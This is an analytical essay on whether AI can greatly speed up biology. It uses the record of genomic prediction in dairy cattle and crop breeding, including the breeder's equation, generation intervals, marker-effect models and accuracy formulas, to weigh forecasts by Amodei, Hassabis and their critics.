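# Limits on AI speed-ups in slow biology: the evidence from genomic prediction in crops and livestock

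## What sets the pace of plant and animal breeding?

Breeders improve a plant or animal population by choosing which of its members become parents. Since about 2009, breeders of some farm animals and crops have been able to predict a candidate's genetic worth from its DNA instead of waiting years to measure it. Their experiments take years, and they had a cheap predictor before most of biology did, so their record is a rare test of the claim that AI will rapidly accelerate biology.

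### A breeding cycle, for a bull and for a grain crop

All breeding programmes repeat the same cycle: mate the chosen parents, raise the offspring, find out which are best, and mate those. Dairy cattle are harder to assess because nearly every trait a dairy farmer cares about (milk, fertility, ease of calving, length of productive life) shows only in females, and only once they have begun to give milk. A bull passes on genes for milk yield but gives no milk, so for more than fifty years breeders used the progeny test, judging a bull by the measured performance of his daughters.

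Van Eenennaam, Weigel and colleagues (2014), in *Applied Animal Genomics*, give the timetable for testing a dairy bull through his daughters' milk production. The breeder mates the bull to a sample of cows when he is 15 months old. His daughters are born when he is two and have their first calves when he is four. After six months of milk records, the breeder can estimate his merit and, if it is high, mate him to the best cows available. His first sons from these cows are born when he is 63 months old. Schaeffer (2006), in *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle*, puts the cost of testing at about 50,000 Canadian dollars per bull in a Canadian scheme that tests 500 young Holstein bulls a year and returns 20 to service.

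In grain crops such as rice and wheat, the descendants of a cross between two varieties differ from one another and do not breed true, so the breeder lets them self-pollinate for six to eight generations until each line is uniform. *Improving global food security through accelerated plant breeding* (Lenaerts, Collard and Demont, 2019) describes this "line fixation" as the middle of three stages, between crossing and field trials. A new variety generally takes about ten years, the last two or so in official tests, and breeders discard roughly 99% of their starting material along the way.

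A breeding cycle can be shorter than ten years, though, because the parents of the next cross need not be finished varieties. Crop breeders measure a cycle from one cross to the next. *Stochastic simulation to optimize rice breeding at IRRI* describes one scheme at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, in which breeders make crosses in year one, grow four self-pollinated generations in year two, start testing lines in year three and reuse the best lines as parents in year five. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, think most public programmes could go faster still by choosing parents straight after the first round of yield trials, or even before the lines are uniform. The remaining trials would then delay only the release of varieties to farmers.

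### The breeder's equation

An individual's breeding value is its genetic merit as a parent, judged by what it passes on to its offspring on average. A calf gets half its genes from each parent, so a bull whose breeding value for milk is 1,000 pounds above average will have daughters about 500 pounds above average if their mothers are average cows. Breeders can't observe breeding value directly. They can observe the phenotype, the trait as measured, which depends on genes, feed, soil, weather and luck. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences.

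Heritability determines how much of the parents' superiority survives into the next generation. Suppose a breeder keeps plants that out-yield the average by 1 tonne per hectare, and the heritability of yield in those trials is 0.3. Their offspring should beat the old average by about 0.3 tonnes. That rise in the population's average genetic merit is the genetic gain, which breeders usually state per year:

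gain per year = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation) ÷ generation interval

Seck, Covarrubias-Pazaran and colleagues (2023), in *Realized Genetic Gain in Rice*, derive the rate of genetic gain from the response to one round of selection, R = h²S, where h² is heritability and S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average. If S is written as i standard deviations of the phenotype, then R = i × h × the genetic standard deviation, because h is the ratio of the genetic standard deviation to the phenotypic one. Here h is the accuracy of selecting on a candidate's own record, and if the breeder uses evidence from daughters or DNA instead, the accuracy of that evidence replaces h. Dividing R by the years per cycle gives the rate of gain per year.

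Selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations. Keeping the best 5% gives an i of about 2.06, and keeping the best 2% gives 2.42. Intensity rises slowly as breeders add candidates. Cobb and colleagues calculate that picking 10 parents from 1,000 candidates instead of from 100 raises gain by only 52%, though breeders must grow and measure ten times as many candidates.

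Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true breeding values, from 0 to 1. Efforts to improve it also have diminishing returns. Raising heritability from 0.6 to 0.8, which in crops usually means paying for more trial sites, increases gain by about 15%, because accuracy rises with the square root of heritability.

The genetic standard deviation is the spread of true breeding values among the candidates for selection. Breeders can do little to widen it within a breed, and inbreeding narrows it.

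The last factor is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born, which includes any time spent waiting for data. Yearly gain is inversely proportional to this interval, so halving it doubles the gain if nothing else changes. Faster selection is usually less accurate, but the net gain can still be much larger. In a simulation by Cobb and colleagues, a rice programme that tests 1,000 uniform lines once in a four-year cycle, at a heritability of 0.3, gains 114 kg per hectare a year. A programme that tests only 100 lines, at half the heritability, but completes a cycle every year gains about 172 kg. The arithmetic is sound, but the heritabilities are assumed, and a real programme might struggle to cross, test and select within a single year.

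### What a perfect predictor would be worth

The figures in this table are illustrative. Selection intensity is 2 and the genetic standard deviation is 1 throughout, so the gains are in genetic standard deviations.

| Case | Accuracy | Generation interval (years) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny-tested bull | 0.90 | 7 | 0.26 |
| Perfect knowledge of the bull, but no earlier use | 1.00 | 7 | 0.29 |
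| Young bull chosen on DNA | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Perfect prediction for the young bull | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.80 |

A DNA test predicts a bull's genetic merit less accurately than his daughters' records do, but it more than doubles the gain because the breeder has the result years earlier. Raising accuracy without shortening the interval adds little (0.29 against 0.26). The last row shows the most that a better predictor could achieve at the same interval. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so improving it from 0.75 can add at most a third to the 0.60. Using the bull sooner can add more. With accuracy still at 0.75 and an interval of 21 months, which is about the earliest that a bull can have sons, the gain is 0.86.

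The 4.5 years saved between the first row and the third were a prediction bottleneck, a delay that exists only because nobody yet knows the candidate's merit. Breeders had to wait for a bull's daughters to grow up and calve before they could judge him by them, and a good enough DNA test makes that wait unnecessary. How much time a test can save depends on the trait. *The revolution in genetic improvement* (2010) contrasts dairy bulls with meat chickens, which breeders can measure directly. A DNA test should therefore save chicken breeders much less time.

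Most of the remaining 2.5 years is a generation-time bottleneck, a delay set by how long the organism takes to mature and reproduce. A bull reaches sexual maturity at about a year and a cow carries her calf for nine months, and knowing more about the bull's genes doesn't shorten either period.

The third kind of delay, the field-trial bottleneck, comes from the seasons and sites that breeders need to measure performance and satisfy regulators. It hardly affects bulls, because a breeding company can sell a bull's semen based on a prediction and review the decision when his daughters' records come in. Crops depend more on trials because a variety that leads in one district or season may trail in the next, which breeders call genotype-by-environment interaction, so one good harvest is weak evidence of a variety's worth. Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2014) report in *Genetic and non-genetic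 long-term trends of 12 different crops* that about 900 varieties from more than 30 species enter official trials in Germany each year. The trials last two or three years at up to 25 locations, and only about a fifth of the varieties are released.

Whether prediction can replace a field trial depends on the trial's purpose. If a breeder runs the trial only to decide which lines to cross next, the delay is a wait for information, and a predictor could remove at least some of it. The trial is still necessary if regulators require it before release or if it supplies the yield records used to train the predictor.

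### Generation interval and generation time

Generation time is the shortest time in which an organism can mature and reproduce, about 21 months for cattle. Generation interval depends on the breeding programme, and under progeny testing it was far longer. Van Eenennaam and colleagues report averages of 7.1 years for the fathers of American artificial-insemination bulls and 3.9 years for the mothers. The 7.1 years exceeds the 63 months of the timetable, presumably because breeders went on using a proven bull for years after his first sons were born. Schaeffer also mentions that selection committees were reluctant to breed from animals too early.

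In annual crops, by contrast, one breeding cycle can contain several generations. In *Evolving gene banks*, Cowling, Li and colleagues (2016) modelled field peas that complete a self-pollinated generation in four months. A cycle took two years with no rounds of selfing before the yield trial, three years with three rounds and four years with five, including a full year for the trial in each case. They therefore prefer the term "cycle time", and the denominator of the breeder's equation for a crop is best read as the years from one cross to the next.

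Cattle breeders choose parents along four paths (fathers of bulls, fathers of cows, mothers of bulls and mothers of cows). Schaeffer calculated the yearly rate of genetic gain by adding up selection intensity times accuracy over all four paths, then dividing by the sum of their generation intervals. Under progeny testing, these totals were 4.68 and 24 years, which gives 0.195 genetic standard deviations a year. With DNA-based selection, the first total fell slightly to 4.55, but the intervals shrank to 6 years, which raised the rate to 0.758, nearly four times the old rate.

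Three of those intervals, however, were set at one year, which is a bull's age at mating, and his calf is born nine months later. Using 21 months instead gives about 0.55, or 2.8 times the old rate. The journal version, *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* (2006), lowered the estimate to a factor of two. A later review of simulated breeding schemes, *Designing dairy cattle breeding schemes under genomic selection*, reports advantages over progeny testing mostly between 12% and 100%. The single bull in the table above, at 2.3 times, is therefore a favourable case, because a whole herd includes ordinary cows whose selection the DNA test barely alters.

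### How breeders measure gain, and how much reaches the farm

The breeder's equation gives an expected gain. Realised gain has to be estimated from records, where the effects of better genes are mixed with the effects of better feed, more fertiliser and more favourable weather.

Dairy records are unusually good for separating genetic effects from environmental ones. Artificial insemination spreads a bull's daughters over many herds and years, so a statistical model can compare relatives under different conditions and estimate each animal's breeding value. Genetic gain is the trend in average breeding value from one birth year to the next. It can be measured in pounds of milk or in money. DairyNZ's *Genetic trends in the national herd* (2025) reports that Breeding Worth, New Zealand's index of a cow's genetic merit for profit, rose by $20 a year over the past decade.

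Crop breeders have two main methods for measuring genetic gain. In an era trial, they grow old and new varieties side by side and fit a line through yield against year of release. They can also analyze decades of past trials, using "check" varieties that appear year after year to separate the effects of the season from those of genetics. Seck and colleagues note that an era trial compares all the varieties directly but usually at only a few sites, while historical trials can cover many more environments but have weaker links between years.

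Both methods can overstate progress. An era trial grows old and new varieties in present-day climate, soil and management, but breeders selected only the new ones for those conditions. It also tends to include only varieties that farmers grew widely, so *Models to estimate genetic gain of soybean seed yield* treats the result as a commercial gain, distinct from the gain in the breeding population. Historical trials are biased because varieties age. Pathogens evolve to overcome a variety's resistance, its yield falls, and the model counts the difference as genetic gain in newer varieties. Because a variety's age is the trial year minus the year it entered testing, a regression on those two dates cannot estimate ageing separately. Laidig and colleagues estimated it by comparing plots with and without fungicide, and found significant losses with age in every cereal.

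Even a correct figure for genetic gain measures potential, and actual yields may not rise as much. *Genetic Base Change Resources* (2025), from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the US national evaluations, compares cows born in 2020 with cows born in 2015. Holsteins gained 1,504 pounds of milk in breeding value but only 793 pounds in actual yield. Jerseys gained 710 pounds in breeding value, while their actual yield fell by 161 pounds. The council attributes the shortfalls of 711 and 871 pounds to environmental change, which includes feeding, housing, weather and anything farmers chose to do differently. Environmental change is calculated by subtracting genetic gain from the change in yield, so if the evaluation overstated genetic merit, the environment would appear worse than it was. The published genetic figures also do not yet include adjustments for inbreeding.

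Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in maize yields comes from genetics. Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022), in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, studied about 3,000 irrigated Nebraska fields a year from 2005 to 2018. They attributed 48% of the rise in farm yields to a run of favourable weather, 39% to agronomy and 13% to genetic yield potential. Yet *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* finds a genetic gain in European maize equal to 75% of the increase in farm yields.

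Some of that difference is probably real, because irrigated Nebraska fields already yield close to what the climate allows. Some also comes from how the figures were calculated. The European figure comes from regressing yield on year of release, which favours new hybrids. The Nebraska figure is what remained after subtracting the effects of weather and agronomy. The agronomy share includes 28 kg per hectare a year from denser planting, which modern hybrids may tolerate better because of breeding. Crediting all of that gain to genetics would roughly double the 13%, but it would still be far short of 75%.

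Farm yields also lag behind those in the trials where breeders prove their gains. In Germany in 2012, average farm yields were 23% below official trial yields for winter wheat and 43% below for rye, and Laidig and colleagues found that such gaps had widened since 1983. A later study of wheat alone, *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016), found that yields rose 32% on farms and 24% in trials between 1983 and 2014. These figures are consistent with a widening gap because farm yields were about 2.5 tonnes per hectare lower than trial yields, so a larger percentage increase on farms could amount to the same number of tonnes or fewer.

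## How much faster is AI expected to make biology?

Breeders can measure their rate of progress, but forecasts of what AI will do for the rest of biology are seldom as exact. The best-known forecast, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Many biologists and drug developers think this is far too fast, because nobody can speed up the biological processes in cells, animals and patients. Others think a capable enough AI would need far fewer experiments than Amodei assumes.

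### Amodei's reasoning

The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and can order materials, direct people and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

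Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He thinks the many biologists who expect little from AI are wrong to picture it as a tool that can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Genomic prediction, in which a statistical model estimates breeding values from DNA, is much closer to the tool those biologists picture.

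Amodei's framework comes from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and Amodei similarly asks how much greater intelligence helps with a given task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. In biology, he thinks the limits are good data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of organisms, plus bureaucracy once trials in people begin. He expects these to limit progress most at first and less as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing a cell test that replaces a test on live animals.

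Amodei bases the tenfold figure on a guess about discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these drive more than half of all progress. He thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

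The CRISPR delay is good evidence that useful knowledge can go unused for decades, but weaker evidence that smarter researchers would have used it promptly. A list of famous discoveries leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and failed, and researchers may have needed experiments to tell which ideas would work.

Amodei accepts that experiments limit the speed-up. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Experiments have a built-in delay, and researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Cell cultures can take weeks, animal studies months and human studies years. If AI doubled the human lifespan, he notes, people might not know within the decade.

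Amodei is more optimistic about clinical trials. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a year per drug, even with a few attempts, would fit comfortably within his decade. But the vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because they worked very well and the pandemic caused enough infections to show it within months. Even if a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease worked just as well, its developers would have to wait for untreated people to fall ill, unless they found an earlier sign of the disease that regulators trusted.

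### What Amodei and Hassabis have said since

In January 2026, Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, after Anthropic's model Claude found what may be a new gene-editing mechanism, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026), he said this would require people to apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

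Amodei was blunter in November, when he said in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) compares this with the founders' letter to investors, which uses the more careful phrase "potentially curing".

Amodei's dates have hardly changed. In 2024 he thought AI might achieve all this in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, which means 2031 to 2036. His "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. The video left out the conditions. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving and that the goals differed from disease to disease. After the listing, Amodei was more cautious again. Open Magazine's *Can AI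 Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials "will still take time", although AI could speed them up substantially.

Anthropic's current work fits the cautious version better. In *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), the company describes partnerships with six drug developers and accepts that Claude must improve further. Constantin reports that the founders' letter credits the company's tools with cutting the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". This speeds up the paperwork, but patients in the trial still take as long as before to respond to the drug.

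Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, which works on drug discovery. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI could end all disease, possibly within ten years (Business Today, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years*, 2025). That September he said he hoped to cut drug discovery from years to months within a couple of years (Bloomberg, *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, 2025). In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that moving the work from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient".

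These last two claims concern discovery, which means finding and designing a drug before it is tested in people. In a 2026 podcast interview that Hvylya summarised, Hassabis said he expected a complete drug-design system in five to ten years and called clinical trials and regulation the harder problem. At Google's developer conference that May, he spoke of "one day solving all disease" but gave no date (Song, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"*). He has not withdrawn the ten-year forecast, but he now expects the design stage alone to take roughly five to ten years.

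### Waiting for cells, patients and committees

Niko McCarty of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, replied to Amodei's 2024 essay soon after it appeared. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty shares Amodei's ambition but thinks many current bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week, human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

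McCarty also thinks biologists understand cells too poorly for AI to reason its way to the answers. If a researcher moves a gene from a cress plant into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody really knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until someone tries it. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal. Better models need better data, which require faster and cheaper experiments, so McCarty wants researchers to improve the experiments. They could cut the price of made-to-order DNA or replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten.

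In his 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman responds to systems such as Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which do in hours the reading and hypothesis-forming that takes a research team weeks or months. He argues that this work rarely determines how long a project takes. Grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, recruiting patients takes years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics committees, legal agreements between universities and peer review add further delays. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

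The 5% is illustrative and covers a narrow set of tasks. An AI that chose better experiments could save time in the other 95% by avoiding the ones that fail. Many of the delays Blekhman describes are also administrative, and people can change them. His own example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that built a laboratory to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs. Much of the speed came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the AI did not save the time. The example also shows that a company with a good reason to hurry can remove a lot of waiting that looks unavoidable.

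The most specific forecast about medicines comes from *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI expects more software, mathematics and early-stage molecular biology by 2030, with physical research advancing proportionally less than digital work. It argues that drugs approved by 2030 are already in development, and that under present rules AI's contributions are unlikely to have produced a medicine on the market by then. Because this forecast depends on the drug pipeline, even a brilliant new AI would barely change it. Epoch AI adds that abundant digital results would create strong incentives to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

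Drug company executives made similar points after Amodei's investor video. Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, called the vision appealing but unlikely, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). He cited large gaps in biological knowledge and the need for randomised trials in people, and expected steady, gradual progress. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had assessed about 50 AI firms on 10,000 compounds and that none had independently produced a viable drug. If that is right, AI has fallen short even at discovery, where Hassabis expects the largest gains. But "independently" is a demanding standard, and the result depends on which systems Vertex tried and when.

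### Could AI do without most of the experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect experiments to hold AI back much less. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can substitute for testing. Old data may already contain the answer, a quicker test may be almost as reliable, or many poor tests run side by side may replace one good one. A planner unsure which of ten guesses is right can sometimes build something that works in all ten cases.

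Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity. Astronomers first tested Einstein's theory on new data during a solar eclipse in 1919, but careful physicists could already trust it because it explained an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods.

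Neither example settles much about biology. Relativity is a compact theory that makes exact predictions, and biologists have no comparable theory for McCarty's cress gene. The genome project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and its main task was reading a molecule. Better machines can do that faster, but no machine shortens the wait for a disease that takes decades to appear.

In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Reed Albergotti (2026), a technology editor at the news site Semafor, expects progress without much theory. Albergotti foresees robotic laboratories that run day and night, with AI choosing each experiment from the results of the last. This would make trial and error cheaper and avoid idle hours, but an experiment on ageing mice would still last as long as the mice take to age.

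### The claims for crops

Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) say in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* that a new crop variety can take a decade or more to reach the market and that AI tools "shorten that timeline greatly". They give no figure for the time saved. They wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with funding from Google's charitable arm.

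Swanson and colleagues describe three uses of AI. It can make the records of seed collections searchable, so that breeders can find useful parents among millions of stored samples. It can measure plants faster and more consistently than people do. And it can help scientists engineer plants, partly through AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Better searching and measuring would save labour and might improve the choice of parents, but breeders would still have to make uniform lines and put them through official tests. Engineering a gene directly into a good variety could avoid some of the crossing, but the new plants would still need field trials. Swanson and colleagues may be right that AI shortens the decade, but to shorten it "greatly", AI would have to reduce the number of growing seasons.

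### What the breeding record can test

The CSIS claim is the easiest to check, because crop breeders have used genomic prediction for years and record how long their breeding cycles take and how fast yields improve. These records can also show whether physical delays remain the main constraint once prediction is easy, as McCarty and Blekhman would expect, and whether breeders then reorganised their work to shorten those delays, as Amodei expects people to do over time.

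A tenfold speed-up would be very hard to achieve in cattle. The progeny-tested bull in the earlier table gave a gain of 0.26 genetic standard deviations a year. Perfect prediction, with the bull's first sons born when he is 21 months old, would give 1.14, or 4.4 times as much. A tenfold gain at the same selection intensity would require a generation interval of about nine months, which is the length of a cow's pregnancy.

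This doesn't refute Amodei, because he believes that scientists can make most major discoveries in parallel, whereas breeding is serial, since each generation has to be born before it can produce the next. Breeders also choose among genetic differences that already exist, so we can learn little from their results about how often an AI would invent something like CRISPR. The statistical models they adopted after 2009 didn't design experiments or run laboratories either. A modest gain from genomic prediction would therefore be weak evidence against the "virtual biologist", while a large one would show how much a far simpler tool can do.

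A dairy breeding company can sell a bull's semen on the basis of a prediction, without waiting for data from his daughters, because a mistake means that some cows perform worse than expected. This is a poor guide to whether regulators would skip a trial in people, since a drug company can't sell a medicine on the same basis.

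## How does genomic prediction work, and what limits its accuracy?

Breeders tried to choose animals by their DNA long before 2009. They looked for markers, which are positions in the DNA that vary between individuals and that a laboratory can read cheaply. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to offspring together, so if a marker lies close to a gene that affects milk yield, a calf with the right version of the marker probably has the right version of the gene. They hoped to find a few such markers for each trait and test young animals for them.

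### Why a few markers were not enough

This approach had only modest commercial success in livestock, according to *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2017). The data were expensive to collect, and researchers struggled to find important genes because most traits that matter to farmers depend on many genes with small effects. One exception is DGAT1, a gene on chromosome 14 with a large effect on milk and fat in Holsteins and Jerseys, but the same region doesn't stand out in Ayrshires or Brown Swiss.

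*Genomic selection in livestock populations* gives two further reasons. The extra gain from marker selection is nearly proportional to the share of genetic variance that the markers explain, so a few markers that explain little variance add little gain. Breeders also had to work out the link between marker and gene separately for each family, because the marker variant inherited with the good version of a gene in one bull's family may be inherited with the bad version in another's.

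The way researchers chose markers made the problem worse. They tested thousands and kept those whose effects looked too large to be chance. Suppose a marker's true effect is 10 kg of milk, the estimate has a standard error of 10 kg, and researchers keep only estimates above 20 kg. If this marker is kept, its estimated effect is more than twice its true effect. Goddard, Wray and colleagues discuss this "winner's curse", which leads breeders to expect larger gains than they get, in *Estimating Effects and Making Predictions from Genome-Wide Marker Data*.

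### Estimating every effect at once

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed that breeders stop searching for the important genes and estimate the effects of all the markers together. In its simplest form, the model for the record of animal i is:

record = mean + (x₁ × β₁) + (x₂ × β₂) + … + (xₘ × βₘ) + error

Each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the animal carries of one version of a marker. Each β is the effect of one extra copy on the trait. The error covers feed, weather, luck and any genetic effect that the markers miss. Once a breeder has estimated the βs, they can predict any animal's breeding value by multiplying each of its marker counts by the matching estimate and adding the results, even if the animal has no trait record of its own.

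Ordinary regression can't estimate the βs when there are more markers than records. With 50,000 markers and 5,000 animals, infinitely many sets of effects fit the records perfectly, and they fit the luck in the records as well as the genetics. The remedy is to penalise large effects. The breeder chooses the βs that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared βs)

where λ is the error variance divided by the variance of the marker effects. The penalty shrinks every estimate towards zero, and it shrinks the poorly supported ones most. For a single marker, the ordinary estimate is multiplied by S ÷ (S + λ), where S is the sum of squared deviations of the marker counts from their mean. If λ is 1,000 and the two versions of the marker are equally common, 200 animals give an S of about 100 and the estimate keeps 9% of its size. With 20,000 animals it keeps 91%. In statistical terms, the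 breeder assumes before seeing the data that the effects come from a distribution centred on zero, which counteracts the winner's curse.

Meuwissen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated animals by estimating the effects of about 50,000 haplotypes, which are combinations of neighbouring markers. When they kept only the largest effects, the accuracy of predictions for the next generation was 0.32. Shrinking all the effects by the same rule raised it to 0.73, even though the rule assumed that every stretch of the genome mattered equally, which was far from true in the simulation. Bayesian methods, which let some stretches matter much more than others, reached 0.85.

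The increase in accuracy from 0.32 to 0.73 shows the value of using every marker, but the further increase to 0.85 depends on the kind of genes the researchers simulated. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011) found no significant difference in average accuracy between Bayesian methods and uniform shrinkage in real laying hens. Breeders have since tried deep learning and language models trained on DNA, which replace the simple sum of marker effects with more flexible functions.

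### The same predictions from relationships

Breeders can get identical predictions without estimating any marker effects, provided that they shrink all the effects by the same rule. They compare the markers of every pair of animals and measure how much DNA each pair shares. The predicted merit of the candidates is then:

C × (G + kI)⁻¹ × (records − mean)

G is the matrix of genomic relationships among the animals with records, C is the matrix of genomic relationships between the candidates and those animals, I is the identity matrix, and k is the error variance divided by the genetic variance. Each prediction is a weighted sum of other animals' records, and the weights depend on how much of the candidate's genome those animals share.

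Breeders did something similar with pedigrees for decades, but a pedigree gives only the expected relationship between relatives. Two full brothers have the same pedigree, so they get the same prediction at birth, although each inherited a different mix of their parents' genes. Markers let a breeder choose between them that early. *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach* (Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams, 2008) points out that at least half of the genetic variance lies among full siblings. On one simple view, described in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, genomic prediction is a better estimate of the proportion of the genome that relatives actually share.

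### From training to a ranked list of calves

Breeders train the model on a reference population, the individuals with both DNA and trait records. For American Holsteins, this meant more than 5,000 progeny-tested bulls whose marker data were available by December 2007, when the first commercial chip for reading about 54,000 cattle markers went on sale. Statisticians use the reference population to estimate each marker's effect on each trait. They do this separately for each breed because the effects differ between breeds.

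To evaluate a newborn calf, the farmer sends a sample of ear tissue or hair to a laboratory, which takes about three days to read the markers. Cheap chips read only some of the markers that the model uses, so a computer program fills in the rest by tracing which stretches of DNA the calf inherited from which ancestor. A second program multiplies each of the calf's marker counts by that marker's estimated effect, adds up the results and combines the total with pedigree information. Breeders can then rank the calf against every other candidate. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) describes a national system that uses 78,964 markers, covers more than 50 traits and evaluates new animals every week. Breeders usually sample calves before they are a month old, and sometimes test embryos before implanting them.

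Wiggans and colleagues tested the predictions by comparing young bulls' evaluations from August 2011, before the bulls had any milking daughters, with the daughters' records in December 2014. The average merit of a bull's parents explained 28% of the variation in the daughters' milk yield, while the genomic evaluation explained 57%. The figure rose from 25% to 73% for fat percentage, but only from 17% to 30% for daughters' pregnancy rate, a trait with low heritability. These percentages understate the quality of the predictions, because chance also affects the daughters' records and because breeders had already discarded the worst bulls. Predicted differences in milk yield were about the right size, with a predicted difference of one pound becoming an actual difference of 0.99 pounds. Predicted differences in the score for feet and legs were too large, with a predicted difference of one point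 becoming an actual difference of about 0.7.

### How many records does accuracy take?

Daetwyler and colleagues derived a formula for accuracy while studying the risk of human disease. In the form that animal breeders now use, it is:

accuracy = √(N h² ÷ (N h² + Me))

N is the number of individuals in the reference population, h² is the heritability of their records, and Me is the number of independent genome segments, which is roughly the number of separate effects the model has to estimate. The original version counted genes or markers instead, but neighbouring ones pass to offspring together, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

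If the records are scaled so that their total variance is 1, the genetic variance is h². Sampling error in each segment's estimated effect adds about 1/N to the variance of the predictions, so Me segments add about Me/N. The variance of the predictions is therefore h² from true merit plus Me/N from noise. The squared correlation between prediction and true merit is the share that comes from true merit, h² ÷ (h² + Me/N), and multiplying top and bottom by N gives the formula.

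The table shows the accuracy for different numbers of records. An Me of 1,000 makes the arithmetic easy but is low for real livestock. Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices*, use 5,000 for pigs and chickens and 15,000 for Holsteins.

| Me | Heritability | 1,000 records | 10,000 records | 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
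| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Breeders raise accuracy by measuring more organisms, but the number they need rises steeply. In the top row, 9,000 extra records raise the accuracy from 0.48 to 0.87, and the next 90,000 add only 0.11. Heritability matters as much as the number of records, because the formula depends on their product. A trait with a heritability of 0.05 needs six times as many records as one with 0.30 to reach the same accuracy, which is why predictions for fertility and health are less accurate than those for milk.

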